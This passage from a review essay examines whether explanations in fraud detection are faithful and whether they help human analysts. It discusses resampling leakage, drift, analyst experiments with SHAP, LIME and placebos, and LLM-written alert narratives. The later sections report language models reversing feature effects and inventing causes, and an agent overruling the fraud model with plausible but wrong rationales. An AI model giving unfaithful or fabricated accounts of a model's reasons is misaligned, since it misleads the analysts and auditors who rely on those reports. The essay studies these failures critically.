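If researchers resample the data by blending real frauds into artificial ones before they divide it into training and test sets, an artificial fraud in the training set may be a blend of two frauds in the test set. The model then learns from information in the test set, so its measured accuracy is too high. The artificial frauds also enter the background data that SHAP uses for comparison. Zafar and Wu (2026), in *Methodological Challenges in Explainable AI for Fraud Detection*, call the result the "explainability-imbalance paradox": the resampling that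 helps a model handle rare fraud reduces the fidelity of its explanations.

The three-feature payment shows how large the effect can be. Suppose artificial frauds make up half of the background data, and each comes from a new device but is otherwise ordinary. SHAP averages over the background payments, so each feature's attribution is the average of its values in the first two rows below.

| Background data | High amount | New device | Country mismatch |
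|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payments | 0.27 | 0.345 | 0.165 |
| Artificial frauds | 0.45 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half of each | 0.36 | 0.173 | 0.208 |

The new device drops from first place to last, although the model and the payment are the same. The attributions in the last row are correct for that background, but they mislead because an analyst will assume the comparison is with normal traffic, where new devices are unusual.

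Splitting the data before oversampling keeps information from the test set out of training, but oversampling can still distort the explanations. If a bank draws its background data from the oversampled training set, that background will include artificial payments and too high a share of fraud. The version of TreeSHAP that uses no separate background data is also affected, because its branch weights come from the training payments, including the artificial ones. Drawing the background from real payments in their natural proportions avoids the problem.

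Uddin and Aziz describe how the contamination happens but do not measure its size. Fraud researchers could copy the design of *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*. That study trained models to predict lung cancer from medical records at several levels of imbalance, then compared their LIME and SHAP explanations with those of a model trained on equal numbers of patients with and without cancer. This comparison measures consistency, so a fraud study would also need a removal test for each model to measure faithfulness.

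### Explanations that go out of date

An explanation can also stop being true when the bank updates the model. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (2022) illustrates this with a logistic regression that learns continuously from new data. As the data changed, the model's decision boundary shifted and the SHAP values changed drastically. They could become invalid after a single update. The paper recommends monitoring for such changes to avoid repeatedly recomputing every explanation.

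In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) used the IEEE-CIS data to measure how much less faithful explanations become as the data changes. The model was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags payments that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. Ozechi trained it on the earliest 60% of payments and applied it to four later periods of 59,054 payments each. An explainer called ExIFFI ranked the features by how much they helped isolate each payment. Ozechi then replaced the top five features with their typical values from the training period and recorded how much the anomaly score changed.

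For the unchanged model, the average movement fell from 3.49% of the score in the first period to 3.17% in the last, a relative decline of 9.1%. The ranking of features changed little, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring periods, so a bank that monitored only the ranking's stability could have missed the decline. Part of the decline may come from the model rather than the explainer. Importance was spreading over more features, so any list of five would have covered less of it.

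Ozechi argues that detection metrics don't reveal when explanations become less faithful to the model, so banks should monitor faithfulness separately. The advice is sensible, but this experiment supports it only weakly. The model's F1 fell by 24% and its PR-AUC by 46% over the same periods, so ordinary monitoring would have detected a problem long before anyone noticed that the explanations had become less faithful.

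Ozechi retrained the model on all the data up to each period and tested the original model's explanations on the new versions. The features in the old explanations moved the new scores 72% to 77% as far as those in fresh explanations did, and at least about 14 times as far as random features. The gap varied little between periods and did not grow steadily. A bank should therefore recompute the explanations of open cases after every update. For a payment that the old model blocked, it should keep the old explanation, which is the correct record of that decision.

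Ozechi found that the payments in this data had changed, but found no sign of a change in the relationship between the features and fraud. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when thieves adopt new tactics.

An average over all payments can hide changes in the explanations of fraud. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Wu (2026) trained XGBoost on three months of synthetic card payments and tracked the average SHAP importance of each feature over the next 21 months. The table gives the average month-to-month change, on a scale where zero means no change.

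| Payments explained | Same model throughout | Model retrained monthly |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| Frauds | 0.057 | 0.074 |
| Top 1% of scores | 0.043 | 0.061 |

With the same model throughout, the explanations of frauds changed nearly five times as much as those of all payments. Small samples fluctuate more, which exaggerates the difference, because each month had only 258 to 592 frauds, compared with 2,000 sampled payments for the overall figure. Wu found that the overall figure rose to 0.017 with samples of 1,000. If it kept rising at that rate, it would be about 0.027 with samples of 400, so the true ratio may be closer to two.

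Wu recommends auditing the payments that analysts review. A bank can't audit confirmed frauds until the labels arrive. It can track the highest-scoring 1% of payments immediately, but retraining changes which payments are in that group, so the explanations may appear to change only because the payments did. A change in the explanations also doesn't prove a fault, because faithful explanations should change when thieves change tactics and the bank retrains its model to catch them.

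### How rarely studies check

Most research on explainable fraud detection doesn't test its explanations. Zafar and Wu reviewed 49 peer-reviewed articles and found that more than 80% judged the explanations by the model's predictive performance. By that measure, a false explanation in the email example would get a top score because the model catches fraud.

In *Explainable AI in Insider Financial Fraud Detection Models*, Ofori, Brown-Acquaye and colleagues (2026) reviewed 107 studies published between 2015 and 2025 and also found that few measured both predictive performance and whether the explanations were faithful. The most common measures were accuracy, in 48 studies, and the area under the ROC curve, in 45. SHAP appeared in 34 studies, attention in 16 and LIME in 15, while counterfactual explanations were rare.

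Uddin's revised results show why a model's performance can't be used to judge the quality of its explanations. XGBoost was the most accurate of the four models and had the highest comprehensiveness on frauds, but the LSTM, the least accurate, had the most stable explanations across retraining.

The test takes too little computing time to justify leaving it out. Uddin replaced the removed features with values from 16 background payments, so measuring both comprehensiveness and sufficiency for 2,000 explanations requires scoring 64,000 altered payments. XGBoost could do that in about a third of a second on Uddin's hardware.

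## Whether explanations help fraud analysts

An explanation is useful to a fraud analyst only if the analyst makes better or faster decisions with it than with the model's score alone. An explanation can accurately describe the model and still not improve those decisions.

### The right comparison

Suppose analysts judge 70% of payments correctly from the payment data alone, 80% when they also see the model's score, and 80% when they see both the score and an explanation. A study without the score-only group would attribute a gain of ten percentage points to explainable AI, although the explanation added nothing.

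In published research, the measured benefit of explanations depends heavily on the comparison group. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles in which people classified cases. People who saw AI predictions with explanations outperformed people with no AI support by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people who saw only the AI's output by just 0.09. This means the average person with explanations did better than about 70% of the unaided group and about 54% of the group with AI alone. The advantage over AI alone was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest.

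Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. No group saw the predictions without explanations, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions.

People can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions, so satisfaction surveys are limited evidence that explanations help. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 professionals compared two explanations of the same suspicious cryptocurrency transactions and rated them on qualities including trust, clarity and usefulness. Their ratings can show which format they preferred, but not which would help them catch more crime.

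### The first experiment with fraud analysts

Jesus and colleagues did include the score-only comparison. They took 1,300 payments from the merchant's review band, chosen so that half were fraudulent. Three professional analysts judged 200 payments from the data alone, then 200 with the score added, then 300 for each of three explanation methods, with the score and the explanation shown. The explanations marked features that raised the score in red and those that lowered it in green. The analysts could only approve or decline.

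| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine payments declined | Average time | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s | −0.02 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s | 0.53 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s | 0.30 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s | 0.15 |

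Seeing the model's score made the analysts 25% faster, but their accuracy fell to barely above chance. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the scores of payments sent for review may mislead analysts because the model is unsure about those payments. Adding explanations raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, but it remained lower than when the analysts worked without the model.

The gain over the score alone was not statistically significant for any explainer, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the experiment as having found a significant gain in accuracy. Jesus and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of 15 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 8 or 9 points, and it leaves open whether explanations helped.

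The results for agreement are weaker still. Kappa measures how much more often the analysts agreed than they would by chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. With the score, pairs of analysts agreed on 63% of the payments that all three judged. Two people who each approved 77% of payments at random would agree on about 65%, so kappa was slightly negative. Only about an eighth of the payments went to all three analysts, so a few different answers could have changed the result considerably. Analysts can also agree on wrong answers. Agreement was highest with LIME, yet the analysts still missed 73% of the frauds.

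The analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster, and they were slowest with it of the three explainers. Jesus and colleagues suspect its repetitive explanations were the cause. Of the model's 111 features, LIME's explanations used 34, SHAP's 89 and TreeInterpreter's 107.

### Counting mistakes in money

Accuracy treats a missed fraud and a refused customer as equally bad, and a $10 payment as no less important than a $1,000 one. For their follow-up experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with percent dollar regret, which is the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions:

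$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\sum_{i \in FP} (\beta + \delta\lambda)\,v_i \;+\; \sum_{i \in FN} \alpha\,v_i}{\sum_{i \in G} (1+\lambda)\,v_i}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of payment $i$, $G$ is the set of genuine payments, $FP$ is the set of genuine payments that analysts refused, and $FN$ is the set of frauds they approved. The other symbols are the assumptions about the merchant's costs described earlier. After a wrong refusal, $\beta = 0.5$ is the chance of losing the sale and $\delta = 0.1$ is the chance of losing the customer. The customer's later business, as a multiple of the purchase, is $\lambda = 3$. On the same scale, $\alpha = 3$ is the cost of an approved fraud, including penalties from card processors and the further fraud it attracts. The researchers chose these values after studying the merchant's data and consulting the analysts.

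A genuine $100 payment is therefore worth $400 to the merchant, $100 now and $300 later. Refusing it costs an average of 0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $80, while approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs $300. With these costs, an analyst who has to choose between approving and refusing should refuse any payment with more than a 21% chance of being fraud, since 0.21 × $300 is about the same as 0.79 × $80.

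Suppose a merchant receives 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. The possible revenue is 85 × $400 = $34,000. An analyst who misses eight frauds and refuses ten genuine customers costs the merchant $2,400 + $800 = $3,200, a regret of 9.4% of possible revenue. Approving everything would cost $4,500, or 13.2%. But the analyst is 82% accurate, compared with 85% for approving everything, so a team that relied on accuracy would choose the more expensive option.

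### The second experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues brought back the same three analysts and gave them new payments from the same merchant, this time with the real fraud rate of 15%. The analysts judged 500 payments in each of seven conditions, and they could now escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they would at work. The researchers assumed that the senior colleague always decided correctly and took ten minutes.

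Two of the conditions used placebo explanations. One listed features picked at random from the model's inputs, and the other listed true but irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the internet address or whether the amount contained a 4. If real explanations did no better than these, any benefit would come from seeing an explanation, whatever its content.

| Information shown | Dollar regret | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
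|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

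No explanation led to lower regret than the score alone, and random features did as well as real explanations. None of the differences in regret was significant across a wide range of assumed costs. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret.

TreeSHAP added 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter added 14. Both differences remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the analyst and the value of the payment. A team that clears 1,000 payments with the score alone would clear about 760 with TreeSHAP in the same time.

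The average times include ten minutes for each escalation. Without those minutes, they would be about 38 seconds with the score, 48 with TreeSHAP and 49 with random features. So about ten of TreeSHAP's 16 extra seconds came from the analysts' own review, and random features added about as much review time. The other six came from a slightly higher escalation rate, which may be due to chance. The score saved 28 seconds per payment, but about 22 of those came from fewer escalations rather than faster reviews.

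The fall in frauds caught has received too little attention. Analysts caught 49% with the score and 38% to 41% with the three explainers. Each condition had about 75 frauds, so the difference for TreeSHAP is roughly eight frauds, and the margin of error is about 13 points either way. The explanations may therefore have caused analysts to miss a substantial number of frauds, or they may have helped slightly. The placebo conditions had similar or lower rates, so if the fall is real, the content of the explanations probably didn't cause it.

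### Why the two experiments disagree

The score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by almost 6 in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference to their more realistic design, including the real fraud rate and the new measure of cost.

The new measure can't fully explain the different results, since the two experiments contradict each other on accuracy too. Applying the second experiment's costs and fraud rate to the first experiment's error rates, and assuming all payments are the same size, gives a regret of 11.6% with data only, 13.8% with the score and 11.5% with SHAP. Regret is still highest with the score, and SHAP still appears to reverse the increase.

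The fraud rate is a better candidate, but it doesn't explain why the score hurt in one experiment and helped in the other. Analysts who expect roughly one fraud in seven will approve most payments and miss many frauds if half the payments are fraudulent, but this would lower accuracy with or without the score. Chance may explain part of the difference. The first experiment had only 200 payments in each of these conditions, and its drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which counted as significant only because Jesus and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.10. The second result deserves more weight because the sample was larger and the task was closer to the analysts' work.

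### More confidence, no better decisions

After each payment in the second experiment, the analysts rated their confidence. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, and 27%, 33% and 36% with explanations from TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME respectively. They also gave the available information a high rating for 54% of payments with the score and 68% with LIME. Yet regret was highest with LIME. Escalations should also fall when analysts are really more certain, but they did not fall significantly.

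The analysts could tell that the placebo explanations were poor. Their confidence fell back to roughly its level with the score alone, and they rated the information lower than when they had no model, even though they could still see the same payment data. But recognising a bad explanation had no measurable effect on their decisions. Asking analysts which explanations they found informative would therefore give a bank sensible answers, but it would not show which explanations reduced fraud losses.

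Added confidence can lead to over-reliance, meaning that people accept a model's output when it is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that explanations written to support an AI's answer cause over-reliance, because readers tend to believe plausible text without checking it closely. It proposes showing such explanations only when a user's trust is low. The participants in that research were not fraud analysts.

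The fraud experiments offer little evidence that red-coloured reasons frightened analysts into agreeing with the model. Frightened analysts would have refused more payments, but the analysts refused 12% to 16% with real explanations and 13% with placebo ones, compared with 17% with the score alone. A fair test of over-reliance would have to compare payments on which the model was right with payments on which it was wrong. That is difficult in a review band, because the model gives no clear verdict there.

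### The limits of both experiments

Three analysts are too few to represent the profession, although they were the merchant's whole team. Interviews after the second experiment showed that they used the explanations differently. One stopped using explanations that made no sense, which made that analyst faster. Another read the explanations carefully and double-checked them. With such differences, explanations could help one analyst and hinder another without the average showing it.

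The researchers also showed the conditions in a fixed order, with the data first, then the score, then the explanations. Practice would normally make people faster, so it can't explain why the analysts slowed down when explanations appeared. But TreeSHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos came last, and by then the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations that didn't help. Comparing TreeSHAP with random features is therefore less reliable than comparing it with the score.

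The analysts in both experiments got no feedback on which of their decisions were wrong. At work they sometimes get this feedback, and over several months they might learn which explanations to trust. At least some of them also appear to have checked the explanations more thoroughly than they would on live payments, which would exaggerate the slowdown.

Finally, all the payments came from the review band, where the model's scores are uncertain. Explaining an uncertain score may not help an analyst much, because the reasons for and against fraud nearly balance. The result may not hold for a bank whose analysts investigate payments with very high scores. But if a merchant sends only uncertain cases to its analysts, the experiment tested the kind of payment for which they would read explanations.

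A big bank could run a larger experiment. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in frauds caught from 49% to 59%, it would need about 390 frauds in each condition. At a fraud rate of 15%, each condition would require 2,600 payments, or around 40 hours of review. A bank with 20 analysts could complete two conditions in half a working day. It could also assign the payments at random, which would solve the problem of order.

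### Students and simulated analysts

The earliest experiment on this question had far more participants, but they were students. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, asked 102 undergraduates to check a model's predictions that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student judged ten of these "alerts" with the model's score, then judged the same ten again with a SHAP explanation. Their accuracy was 59% without the explanations and 61% with them.

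Unlike the fraud experiments, this one gives positive evidence that the effect was small. Weerts and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude a difference larger than a chosen size, and ruled out a difference of more than five points. Mental effort was also practically the same. However, the students had already answered before they saw the explanation and may have been reluctant to change their answers. The data also had only five features, few enough for a person to take in without help.

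A second experiment avoided both problems. Its 57 participants were mostly graduate students. The cases were pupils who might pass or fail mathematics, each described by 13 features, and no participant saw the same case twice. SHAP again made no significant difference, but the uncertainty was much larger. The results are compatible with anything from SHAP halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6.

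The written comments suggest how SHAP can change people's thinking without improving their answers. For one pupil, SHAP gave a large value to the number of absences. Of the 29 participants who saw the explanation, 11 mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see it. In the first experiment, students treated an explanation that matched their intuition as evidence that the prediction was correct, and mentally adjusted the score when the explanation seemed odd. This habit is risky for a fraud analyst, because a false alert can have a sensible explanation.

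Experiments with professionals are expensive, so Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, tried replacing the analysts with a model. They trained a random forest to recognise fraud from what the analysts had seen: the payment data, the score and, in three of the four versions, an explanation. They used 1,000 payments to train each version and 500 to test it. The model might find any useful information that the analysts had overlooked in an explanation.

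| Dollar regret | Fraud model alone | Simulated analyst | Real analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

Each row comes from a different set of payments, and some sets were harder than others, so the rows can't be compared directly, even though the simulated analyst seems to do best with TreeInterpreter. The fraud model's performance alone gives a rough measure of each set's difficulty. Compared with the fraud model alone, the simulated analyst reduced regret by 27% without explanations, 26% with TreeSHAP, 30% with TreeInterpreter and 37% with LIME. Martin and colleagues found no significant difference between any explainer and the score alone, which matches the result for the real analysts.

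This match is weaker support than it appears. A method such as TreeSHAP computes its explanation from the payment and the model, so the explanation contains no new facts about the customer. It helps a person mainly by making the important facts easier to find. A random forest benefits much less from this because it can process all 112 columns without fatigue or time pressure. A simulation can identify an explanation that carries a useful signal, but it can't show whether the explanation would keep a busy analyst from overlooking something. The simulated analysts were also no better than the original fraud score at predicting which individual payments the real analysts would refuse.

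### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies with investigators mostly compare a complete new system with the old way of working. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Three analysts used it for a month. The number of alerts rose from 211 a month under the bank's old rules to 302, and the share that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to 89%. That is an increase from about 129 worthwhile alerts a month to 269. But the new system also had a new detection model, which could account for the whole improvement. The analysts said that the system's written explanations made alerts easier to sort, but this evidence comes from feedback sessions, not from a comparison with the same alerts without explanations.

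*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) has a stronger design but the same gap. In a preregistered experiment, 14 analysts from Chinese securities regulators looked for companies that exaggerate their use of AI. They were randomly assigned to use standard tools either alone or with a model's evidence reports. Those with the reports detected 28.3 percentage points more cases and finished 43.1% faster, without significantly more false alarms. This is good evidence that the system helped, but it doesn't show how much of the gain the analysts would have had from only a list of the claims the model flagged as doubtful.

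Bagashvili (2025), in *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, randomly assigned 52 staff at a bank in Georgia to work with or without a language-model assistant. This kind of experiment can show whether the assistant is useful, but it doesn't test whether explaining a fraud score is useful.

Researchers still have so little evidence that they have to guess basic facts about analysts' work. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, assumes that a review takes a median of six minutes, because there is no public source for the figure. It also assumes that analysts stop 85% of account takeovers and 55% of payments in which a fraudster has tricked the customer, while wrongly refusing 3% of genuine payments. The merchant's analysts took about a minute, caught less than half the frauds and refused 12% of genuine customers when they had the score. They were reviewing a different kind of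 payment, so their results don't disprove the simulator's assumptions. But a bank that relied on those assumptions to decide how many analysts to hire could end up with far too many or too few.

*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) lists a controlled study of reviewers among the research still missing. The study would measure accuracy, time, disagreement and over-reliance with and without case summaries from a language model. Researchers could use the same design to test any type of explanation, as long as every reviewer sees the score.

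Such a study should also include placebos, because even meaningless explanations can affect decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to recognise deceptive texts using highlighted words. Highlights from LIME improved their decisions, but so did highlights on random words. Without the random highlights for comparison, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from LIME's choice of words.

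### What analysts asked for

The merchant's analysts wanted explanations that they could check quickly. They asked how the highlighted features related to past decisions and how accurate similar explanations had been on earlier payments. One suggested putting all the important information in a single window to avoid scrolling. Adding a list of reasons to an already full screen gives analysts more to scroll through. *Aiding Humans in Financial Fraud Decision Making* also notes that investigators already have to combine alerts, transaction histories, social media and legal rules, and that tools for explaining individual alerts add more information.

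Martin and colleagues went further and tested removing most of the payment data, leaving only the score and the explanation. With TreeInterpreter, their simulated analyst did almost as well as with the full data, with a regret of 7.2% compared with 7.1%. With TreeSHAP regret rose from 8.1% to 9.7%, and with LIME from 10.3% to 15.2%. The shorter display could save time, but it would probably make genuine customers harder to recognise. The analysts rated features from 0 to 4, and those in TreeInterpreter's explanations averaged 2.2 as reasons to suspect fraud but only 1.3 as reasons to approve. The analysts said that all the features matter about equally when a payment is genuine. Six features can be enough to raise a suspicion, but an analyst may need the full data to dismiss it, and 85% of the payments in the band were genuine.

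A display that hides information would also prevent analysts from checking the model's reasons. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) studied analysts who decide whether several crimes belong together. These analysts often compared the AI's suggestions with their traditional analysis of the offenders' behaviour, and the paper recommends building that analysis into the tool. For a fraud analyst, the equivalent might be a link from "new device" to a list of the customer's previous devices.

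These requests are also opinions, and the second experiment showed how far opinions can differ from results. Nobody has yet tested whether a rearranged screen or a record of past accuracy improves fraud analysts' decisions. Their needs may also change from week to week. The merchant's analysts said that managers set different priorities for different clients and seasons, and that speed can matter more around Black Friday.

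### Training, debugging and audit

These experiments tested only one use of explanations. A list of reasons that doesn't improve a one-minute decision might still help a new analyst learn, a developer find a fault, or an auditor reconstruct what happened. The experiments provide no evidence for or against these other uses.

The case for using explanations in debugging is the strongest, because there are examples of it working. Attributions led developers to look into how an account-takeover model treated older customers, and they can expose a column that leaks the fraud label. A developer can also spend an afternoon on a strange pattern across thousands of payments, which an analyst with a queue can't do. Checking the model and reviewing cases may also be different people's jobs. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) reports that at one bank the money-laundering analysts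 who received explanations were generally not responsible for judging the quality of the model's output, which was the job of quality-assurance analysts. A bank could therefore give detailed explanations to its quality-assurance analysts without slowing down the analysts who review cases.

Evidence is missing on whether explanations help train fraud analysts. Trainees might learn from explanations which details to look at, or they might learn to copy the model's mistakes. A bank could find out by training one group with explanations and another without, then testing both on new payments without explanations. The published experiments didn't include such a test, and Haag left out studies that gave explanations after a task to help people with later tasks.

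An audit needs a record of why the bank acted, which an explanation of the fraud score often doesn't provide. Suppose a payment gets a high score because of a new device and an unfamiliar delivery address. The analyst finds that the address is the customer's office and approves the payment. The SHAP values correctly show why the score was high, but the reason for the approval is in the analyst's note. If the bank kept only the SHAP values, an auditor would see reasons to suspect the payment but not why the analyst approved it.

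Explanations are more valuable to an auditor when no person made the decision. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank where a model closes some money-laundering alerts automatically. Investigators write a comment describing the outcome when they close an alert, but the file for an alert closed by the model contains only its risk score. An employee worried that the bank might be unable to explain fully why the model had closed some alerts and not others. A faithful explanation would provide the missing reasons, even though no analyst would read it at the time.

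A bank can compute and store an explanation for every decision in case someone needs it later, without showing it to everyone. Developers and auditors can have access, and analysts can open the explanation with a click when they want it. Analysts would then spend the extra ten seconds only on payments where they expected the explanation to help, and the bank could measure whether it helped.

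## Explanations written by language models

Some banks now use a large language model to write up fraud alerts in ordinary sentences. The language model may translate an existing feature attribution into prose, investigate the alert by looking up records and reaching its own verdict, or justify a verdict it has been given. The resulting reports may look alike to an analyst, but only a translation describes the model that scored the payment.

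### One payment, three reports

The payment used earlier to illustrate Shapley values scored 0.80 because of a high amount, a new device and a country mismatch. Suppose the customer bought a plane ticket to Lisbon last week and made the payment over an internet connection there.

| Report | What the language model receives | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The score and the SHAP values | "The new device raised the score most (0.345), then the high amount (0.27) and the country mismatch (0.165)." |
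| Investigation | Access to the bank's records | "The customer bought a ticket to Lisbon last week, and the connection is in Lisbon. The payment is probably genuine." |
| Justification | The payment and the verdict "fraud" | "A large purchase from an unknown device abroad is typical of a stolen card." |

Suppose the bank switches to a fraud model that uses only the age of the customer's email address and happens to give the same score. A correct translation would have to change completely, while the investigation and the justification could stay the same. Those two explanations may be right about the customer, but they are not evidence of how the fraud model works.

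A justification is also weak evidence about the customer, because the language model could have defended the opposite verdict just as fluently. If it had been given the verdict "genuine", it could have written that people often make large purchases from a new phone on holiday.

The problem remains when the language model scores the payments itself. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), language models classified financial records and stated whether each feature had a positive, neutral or negative impact. Their statements agreed poorly with the SHAP values of their predictions.

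### Translating SHAP values into prose

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes a money-mule detection system at the Singapore bank OCBC that uses a language model to translate SHAP values into prose. The system computes SHAP values for 280 features, passes the ten largest to the model, and instructs it to cite nothing else. The model turns an entry such as `txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum: SHAP = +0.34` into "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline".

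Evaluators rated three language models' explanations of 20 alerts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written which explanation. The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 4.20 for factual accuracy but only 2.90 for completeness. The weakest of the three scored 2.55 for accuracy. A common error was to exaggerate SHAP values, sometimes tenfold. These values are in log-odds, so a value of 0.34 multiplies the odds that the customer is a mule by 1.4, whereas 3.4 would multiply them by 30. All 20 customers were confirmed mules, so the ratings don't show what the language models would write about an innocent customer.

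Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens published a much larger count of translation errors in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (November 2026). Five language models each explained 400 unfavourable predictions about borrowers, employees, school pupils and law school applicants, using the three features with the largest SHAP values. The table shows how often the models correctly stated a feature's value, whether it raised or lowered the risk, and its place in the ranking.

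| Language model | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| ministral-14b | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the direction errors, the text presented a fact in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. For example, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but gpt-4o-mini said the opposite in 37 of 39 cases. In a third of the school cases, all three top features pointed towards passing. The two Mistral models sometimes made up a problem to explain the bad outcome in these cases, such as past "challenges" for pupils who had never failed a class.

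In fraud work, such errors would hide the facts an analyst needs to clear a false alert. In the fraud ring described earlier, account A's score fell slightly because A shares an address with two trusted customers. A weak language model could easily list "shares an address with two other accounts" as a red flag.

Giving the language model extra background can also introduce false causes into its explanations. In its prompts, gpt-4o-mini was told that the prediction had not used the pupils' health, yet it mentioned health in 28% of its texts about pupils in poor health. In nearly half of those mentions, it presented health as affecting the result.

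The more expensive language models made fewer errors, and none of the five is among the strongest available in late 2026, so the best current models probably have lower error rates. But OCBC runs its language model on its own hardware to keep customer data inside the bank, and a bank that does this can't simply buy access to the most accurate model.

### Checking a translation against the SHAP values

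Software can check a translation because the correct answer is known. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) started with 100 texts about four features each, chosen because they were the worst of four batches. In these texts, 96% of the directions and 99% of the values were correct, but 31 texts contained at least one error because each text made several such statements.

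A language model then extracted each text's claims into a table, an ordinary program compared them with the SHAP values, and the language model rewrote the text wherever they differed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this cut the number of faulty texts from 30 to 3. (The starting number is 30 rather than 31 because the extraction step gave a slightly different result when repeated.)

He and Martens also tried adding a critic to make the prose flow better. After the rewriting, 25 to 28 texts were faulty, and the ranking of features was less accurate than before. To make the prose smoother, the critic sometimes recommended changes that made it less faithful, such as grouping similar features together or reversing a feature's effect to fit common sense.

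The check's extraction step makes mistakes because words like "slightly" and "minor" don't show clearly which feature mattered more. The check also ignores the reasons that language models add. For example, one text about a football match attributed a team's many fouls to a likely lack of discipline, which was not in the SHAP values. In fraud detection, the check would also pass "The new device suggests that someone has stolen the card details."

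*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026), which concerns education data, adds an arithmetic test. The baseline, the cited contributions and any remainder must add up to the prediction, and every number in the explanation must come from that sum. For the example payment, the sum is 0.02 + 0.345 + 0.27 + 0.165 = 0.80. The test would catch a tenfold error like those at OCBC.

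### An agent that investigates

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, from July 2026, combines graph features, SHAP values and an investigating agent, using simulated PaySim payments. Its fraud model is XGBoost with added graph features that describe links between accounts. Over all test payments, these features didn't help (average precision was 0.761 with them and 0.768 without). But when the researcher added artificial five-account fraud rings, the model caught all 39 test payments from those rings with the graph features and 30 without them. Other payments from the same rings were in the training data, so a completely new ring might be harder to catch.

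The agent used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to investigate 60 payments with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent. For each one, it could look up the payment, the score with its five largest SHAP values, the accounts' connections, and the distance to the most similar past frauds and genuine payments. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and write a rationale.

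The agent classified 39 payments correctly (65.0%). Treating every score of at least 0.5 as fraud would have classified 43 correctly (71.7%). The agent overruled the fraud model eight times and was wrong in six of them, each time with a coherent rationale. That split could easily arise by chance (p = 0.29), so it doesn't prove that the agent made decisions worse, but it gives no reason to think the agent made them better.

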